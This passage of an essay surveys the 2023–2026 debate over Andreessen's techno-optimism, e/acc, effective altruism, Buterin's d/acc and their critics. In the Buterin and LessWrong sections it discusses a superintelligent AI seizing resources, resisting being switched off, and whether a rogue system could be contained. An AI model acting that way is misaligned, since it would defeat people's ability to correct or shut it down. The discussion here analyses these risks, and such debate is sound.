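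Andreessen is less opposed to redistribution than his tone suggests. He sees "no conflict" between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, and says that markets create the wealth that pays for it. But he opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". His disagreement with his critics is therefore partly about how much to redistribute and on what terms, and a society could both grow quickly and tax its billionaires.

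### The article's own evidence

Bhalla and Robinson complain that Andreessen asserts things without evidence, so it was fair for the Hacker News commenter mypastself to examine their own sourcing. But mypastself's objection conflated two of their claims. In Current Affairs, they link the hoarding of vaccines to "more than a million" avoidable deaths, and they separately write that the market "already kills millions" by distributing goods according to people's ability to pay.

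The second claim needs more support. Bhalla and Robinson cite an estimate that universal health care and public health measures could prevent 15.6 million deaths a year. They argue that if preventing a life-saving AI is murder, as Andreessen claims, these deaths must be "mass murder by markets". But the deaths have many causes, including war, corruption and governments too poor to run hospitals, and the estimate doesn't separate out the ones that markets cause. The argument works well as a parody of Andreessen's reasoning, but as a serious charge it has the same fault as his, because it treats every failure to save a life as a killing.

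Nasrudith and ethanbond took up a broader complaint about whether critics contribute anything. Andreessen ends with "It's time to build", and the site's many programmers and founders would naturally ask what his critics have built, though programmers also value a good bug report from someone who couldn't fix the bug. The article contains proposals, such as the wealth tax, but offers little on how to develop AI.

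### Futurism and fascism

The commenters mbgerring, bartimus and cma discussed the manifesto's links to Italian Futurism and fascism. Andreessen paraphrases "a manifesto of a different time and place" without naming it. Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) traces the passage to the seventh maxim of Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909. Two sentences, on the beauty of struggle and the aggressive character of masterpieces, come straight from Marinetti. In the third, Marinetti called for poetry to be a violent assault on unknown forces, and Andreessen replaced poetry with technology.

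Marinetti co-wrote the *Fascist Manifesto* in 1919. He walked out of the Fascist party's congress the following year but later returned to the movement. Andreessen also names him as one of his patron saints, so the borrowing was deliberate. It appears in a section of Andreessen's manifesto titled "Becoming Technological Supermen", where he also declares that "we are conquerors".

In Current Affairs, Bhalla and Robinson take this to mean that Andreessen envisions a race of "technologically-augmented" supermen. The text is tamer. Under the alarming heading, he recommends technical education, practical skills and teamwork. He names authoritarianism and collectivism as enemies, wants liberal democracies to be strong, and says that technology doesn't care about anyone's race or religion. Unlike Marinetti, who glorified war, he praises markets for diverting people who would otherwise raise armies.

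Andreessen's programme is not fascist, but the two writers are alike in admiring aggression and treating caution as a kind of weakness. That attitude would be harmless enough in a poem, but it is less suitable for deciding how carefully to test a powerful machine, because it makes anyone who asks for another test look like a coward.

### Who owns the word

Tim333 pointed out that the term techno-optimism is older than Andreessen's manifesto. The backlash is older too. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) attacked the idea using the example of house prices. Before the 2008 crisis, forecasting models made no allowance for a collapse in prices because the historical data contained none. Similarly, a long record of technologies that turned out well can't rule out one that doesn't. The essay's target was Pessimists Archive, a collection of old panics about new inventions. Andreessen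 later named its Twitter account as one of his patron saints.

Economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto, but wrote in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, that it didn't quite capture what he meant by the term. He offered his own definition. Vitalik Buterin offered another in his November reply to Andreessen, which favoured some technologies over others.

The difference matters because Bhalla and Robinson criticise optimism of any kind, not only Andreessen's. In *Current Affairs* they call it "always a dangerous philosophy" and trace it to Gottfried Leibniz, who held that this is the best of all possible worlds. Voltaire mocked that view in *Candide* through Dr Pangloss, who finds a good side even to his own syphilis. Bhalla and Robinson describe an optimist as someone who expects things to turn out well without anyone having to do much.

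Andreessen closes by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is open and people therefore have a duty to "fight for a better world". The comparison with Pangloss doesn't fit that kind of optimism, but it is fair when Andreessen writes of a machine that spirals upward for ever and of problems that more technology can always solve. A person can accept the duty without believing that progress is guaranteed. Someone who thinks the future is open has good reason to work on new medicines, and just as much reason to work on existential risk, which comes first on Andreessen's list of enemies.

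## Accelerationists, effective altruists and their critics, November and December

OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within days. Reports attributed the dismissal to worries about the dangers of AI, so many observers saw it as a fight between effective altruists on the board and accelerationists who supported Altman. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" the day after the dismissal, as Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. He also shared a thread in which a company founder told "doomer people" that their "ridiculous stunt" had discredited them.

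Beff Jezos accused effective altruists of infiltrating companies and urged his followers to choose board members friendly to e/acc. David Sacks, then a venture capitalist, wanted founders and investors to replace the board and turn the non-profit into an ordinary company. Christian Lewis, a young entrepreneur, wrote "We really are at war now" eight hours after the dismissal, according to The Independent.

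The facts fitted this story badly. Lichtenberg acknowledged that nobody outside the company knew exactly why the board had acted. Altman, supposedly the accelerationist, had signed the May statement on extinction risk. Lichtenberg described Elon Musk as the leader of the doomers, but Musk had also praised Jezos's memes, according to Baker-White. OpenAI's structure could have produced a clash without either ideology, because a non-profit board with a mission to benefit humanity controlled a subsidiary that made money for investors.

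### Doctorow and the shared belief

Three essays circulating by 27 November rejected the choice between the two camps. In *The real AI fight*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2023) argued that both camps wrongly expect a program for predicting the next word to become a conscious superbeing if it gets enough data and computing power. He compared this to breeding ever faster horses in the hope of getting a locomotive.

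He would rather talk about the AI that companies already use, such as the system the American insurer Cigna used to deny claims. He doesn't oppose the technology itself, and on his blog, Pluralistic, he praises a small human rights group that used a language model to extract police officers' names and roles from wrongful conviction files in New Orleans. He judges a system by whether the people running it treat others as people or as instruments.

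Doctorow's description of accelerationists fits Jezos better than Andreessen. Doctorow writes that they also believe AI could annihilate or enslave humanity, but Andreessen had spent much of his June essay denying that it could.

The best reply to Doctorow is that the danger doesn't depend on consciousness, much as Patel told Andreessen that it doesn't depend on desires. Doctorow's comparison with horses also assumes that language models can't lead to much more general abilities, and AI's progress since 2023 has made that assumption less plausible. He is right that attention is limited, and that talk of godlike machines helps companies sell software. But some remedies, such as a law requiring companies to test their systems and report failures, would help both a patient whose insurer had wrongly rejected a claim and people trying to prevent a catastrophe.

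Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* makes a similar complaint, using a five-foot-square map of ideologies. E/acc and effective altruism would sit about an inch apart on it, and AI ethics, the study of harms that AI causes now, would be three feet away. This is a fair description of the two movements' hopes for the far future, but it is less useful for deciding what to do next, because they disagree about whether AI is likely to end in disaster.

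Hacker News users may have argued about Doctorow's essay. A poster called MNByChoice wrote on another forum that the "Orange Site", a nickname for Hacker News, was "upset and turned off" by it, but this is one person's impression. Searches have found no Hacker News thread on the essay, or on the pieces by White, Buterin and Forbes described below, though such threads may exist.

### White and the "philosophical veneer"

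Doctorow drew on an essay in Citation Needed by Molly White, who argues that both philosophies give a "thin philosophical veneer" to what the technology industry wanted to do anyway. She says either can justify almost anything. An effective altruist can justify taking a job at a weapons company because the salary will pay for donations, and ordering takeaway every night because an hour of earning is too valuable to spend cooking. An accelerationist can dismiss any harm by pointing to future benefits. White asks where to find the billionaires who adopted one of these philosophies and concluded that their fortunes were indefensible.

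White cites the £15 million that prominent effective altruists spent on a manor near Oxford for conferences, and the three mansions Andreessen bought in Malibu. She reads his manifesto as nostalgia for a time when the public revered founders and regulators left them alone.

The mansions, like the profits of Andreessen's bootleggers, are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The charge also fits effective altruism less well than e/acc. White concedes that some effective altruists give away a large part of their income and live modestly. Many also want limits on AI that would cost the industry a lot of money. If OpenAI's board did act on effective altruist ideas, which is uncertain, it put an extremely valuable company at risk for them, which is hard to explain if the ideas are only a veneer. White could answer that financial interests prevailed, since Altman got his job back.

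E/acc requires much less sacrifice. Investors and founders who adopt it can carry on investing or founding companies, with the added satisfaction of believing that their work helps the universe. That helps explain why e/acc is popular with them, though it doesn't make the philosophy false.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was friendlier to both sides. His essay, which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen's manifesto, accepts that delay does harm and that AI could kill everyone.

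*My techno-optimism* (2023) starts with a chart of life expectancy over the past century. Both world wars appear as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh them. Buterin is therefore uneasy about slowing technology down, and he thinks American regulators are far too slow to approve drugs. He disagrees with Andreessen about where the progress came from. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar power became cheap after decades of research and public funding. Buterin credits both successes to "intentional action" rather than a techno-capital machine.

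He also thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. A superintelligent system with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources that people use and to protect itself from people who might try to switch it off. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5–10% on average. Even if people survive, he fears that they would become the machines' pets, or that a tiny elite could use AI to watch a whole country and control it with robot armies instead of soldiers who might refuse orders.

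The usual remedy for such dangers is to put somebody in charge, which Buterin distrusts. He calls OpenAI's governance an "abject failure" because five people made a huge decision in secret and refused to explain it. His alternative is d/acc, in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Developers should speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, especially those that work without a central authority, and be careful with the rest. He has four kinds in mind:

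- infrastructure that keeps people alive when supply chains fail, which he expects would cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war
- protection against pandemics, such as air filters, early detection and vaccines that local factories can make quickly
- computer security, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove, for example, that they are a citizen without revealing which one
- tools against fraud and falsehood, such as Twitter's Community Notes, which favours corrections that users across the political spectrum approve

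Buterin describes d/acc to accelerationists as a more selective form of e/acc, and to effective altruists as a rebranding of their own idea of differential technology development. Being open to both groups makes d/acc attractive, but people who support air filters can still disagree about whether to build a superintelligence.

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) admires Buterin's essay but asks who would pay for the technologies it calls for. Safety is often a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they paid for it, so markets supply too little. Nielsen points out that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin says that maximising profit won't produce the right technologies, but he doesn't specify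 how to change the market. Nielsen also doubts that anyone can sort technologies neatly into offensive and defensive ones, since many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive.

### Whether there would be a second try

On 28 November, habryka (2023) posted Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism* to LessWrong, where a commenter made the most serious objection to it. Buterin argues that when one version of a civilisation's technology causes a problem, people can fix it with the next. His examples are smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, all of which went on for years while people worked on them. The commenter objected that with a superintelligence there might be only one try, because if the first bad version kills everyone, nobody will be left to build the next.

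Nielsen raises a related worry about "recipes for ruin", undiscovered technologies that are easy to make and could destroy civilisation. He thinks that if any exist, the only sensible policy is to avoid discovering them, which d/acc doesn't address. Nick Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world", which alarmed e/acc's founders, describes the same danger.

Another LessWrong commenter replied that the danger depends on how much an AI gains from extra computing power. If its ability grows with the logarithm of its computing power, each tenfold increase adds the same amount, so a rogue system can't get far ahead of its rivals just by seizing more chips. People who still controlled most of the chips and weapons could contain it with weaker AI they trusted. That defence fails if the returns are much steeper or a rogue system finds a better algorithm. The commenter thought the evidence of 2023 favoured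 diminishing returns but admitted that the evidence couldn't rule out a better algorithm.

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin calls superintelligence the "elephant in the room" and warns that the strongest AI might pull ahead so quickly that nothing could restore the balance, so he doesn't rely on fixing problems afterwards. He also doesn't trust competition among many AIs to prevent this. Ethereum's developers had to make a deliberate effort to cut the share of its network that depended on one program from over 70% to under 45%. He reports nine polls in which most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it. Nielsen noted that Buterin's followers, many of them cryptocurrency enthusiasts, were bound to dislike central control.

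Buterin's preferred answer is for people to merge with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually by uploading their minds. This probably comes too late to answer the objection. A faster connection to a computer doesn't speed up the brain, and brain implants need years of medical trials, while an AI developer mainly needs more chips. The rest of d/acc is still worth doing, because cleaner indoor air and better computer security would save lives even if superintelligence never arrived. But if there is only one try, d/acc needs a way to delay the most dangerous systems until people know how to control them. Buterin comes close to this when he asks whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing a few companies.

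### The naming of Guillaume Verdon

On 1 December Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who ran the AI hardware start-up Extropic. Its reporters compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon speaking, and checked details Jezos had let slip against Verdon's life. Even writers who thought his ideas dangerous condemned Forbes for exposing him. The best defence of the article is that Verdon stood to gain from the rapid AI development he was promoting, and his readers hadn't known it. Asking about his financial interest was as reasonable as Andreessen's asking in June who profits from the fear of AI.

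Verdon acknowledged the account and began speaking openly. He told Baker-White that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. According to Wikipedia's article on the movement, which cites The New York Times, he and Bayeslord aim to "usher in the next evolution of consciousness" and create "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms".

The Independent reported that critics objected to Verdon's comfort with machines replacing biological humans, and that a supporter called this evolution, not extinction. That distinction would be meaningful if people chose the change for themselves over many generations, but if machines simply displaced them, "evolution" would be a euphemism for extinction.

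Most of e/acc's followers probably wanted something more modest. The New Atlantis attributes the movement's popularity to a wider frustration among technologists, many of whom had nothing to do with AI but joined because they were tired of public suspicion of their industry. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist quoted in Fortune, had warned in October that treating so much of society with "withering contempt" would turn people against growth.

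### From 2024 to 2026

Altman's return gave e/acc a burst of momentum, but it didn't last. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one writer said the movement had peaked in the summer of 2024 and was mostly dead. A commenter recalled large e/acc meet-ups in London that had since stopped, though smaller ones continued under other names. The writer attributed the decline to the spread of AI, since believing in it no longer set anyone apart once everybody was using it. Others pointed out that the movement gave its members little to do except post. Many of e/acc's opponents use LessWrong, so its users had reason to welcome the decline, but some sympathisers replied too. They described a loose group with varied opinions, many of whose members had never used the label.

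One commenter thought e/acc had tied itself to Donald Trump's movement and then faded because it got what it wanted, a technology industry free to build. Another thought most accelerationists weren't political. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* also connects Andreessen's manifesto and e/acc with the industry's support for Trump, but describes the result as a disappointment for the industry. At least one ally, Sacks, did gain influence by becoming an adviser to the president.

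Buterin published a follow-up essay on d/acc about a year after the first. *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) ended a one-day summit on the idea at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference. The summit covered subjects from biological defence to decentralised AI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, interviewed Buterin and advertised a programme for founders of defensive technology start-ups.

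In 2026 Buterin and Verdon debated in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast episode from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. They started with thermodynamics and after 54 minutes turned to the question of whether to slow AI down.
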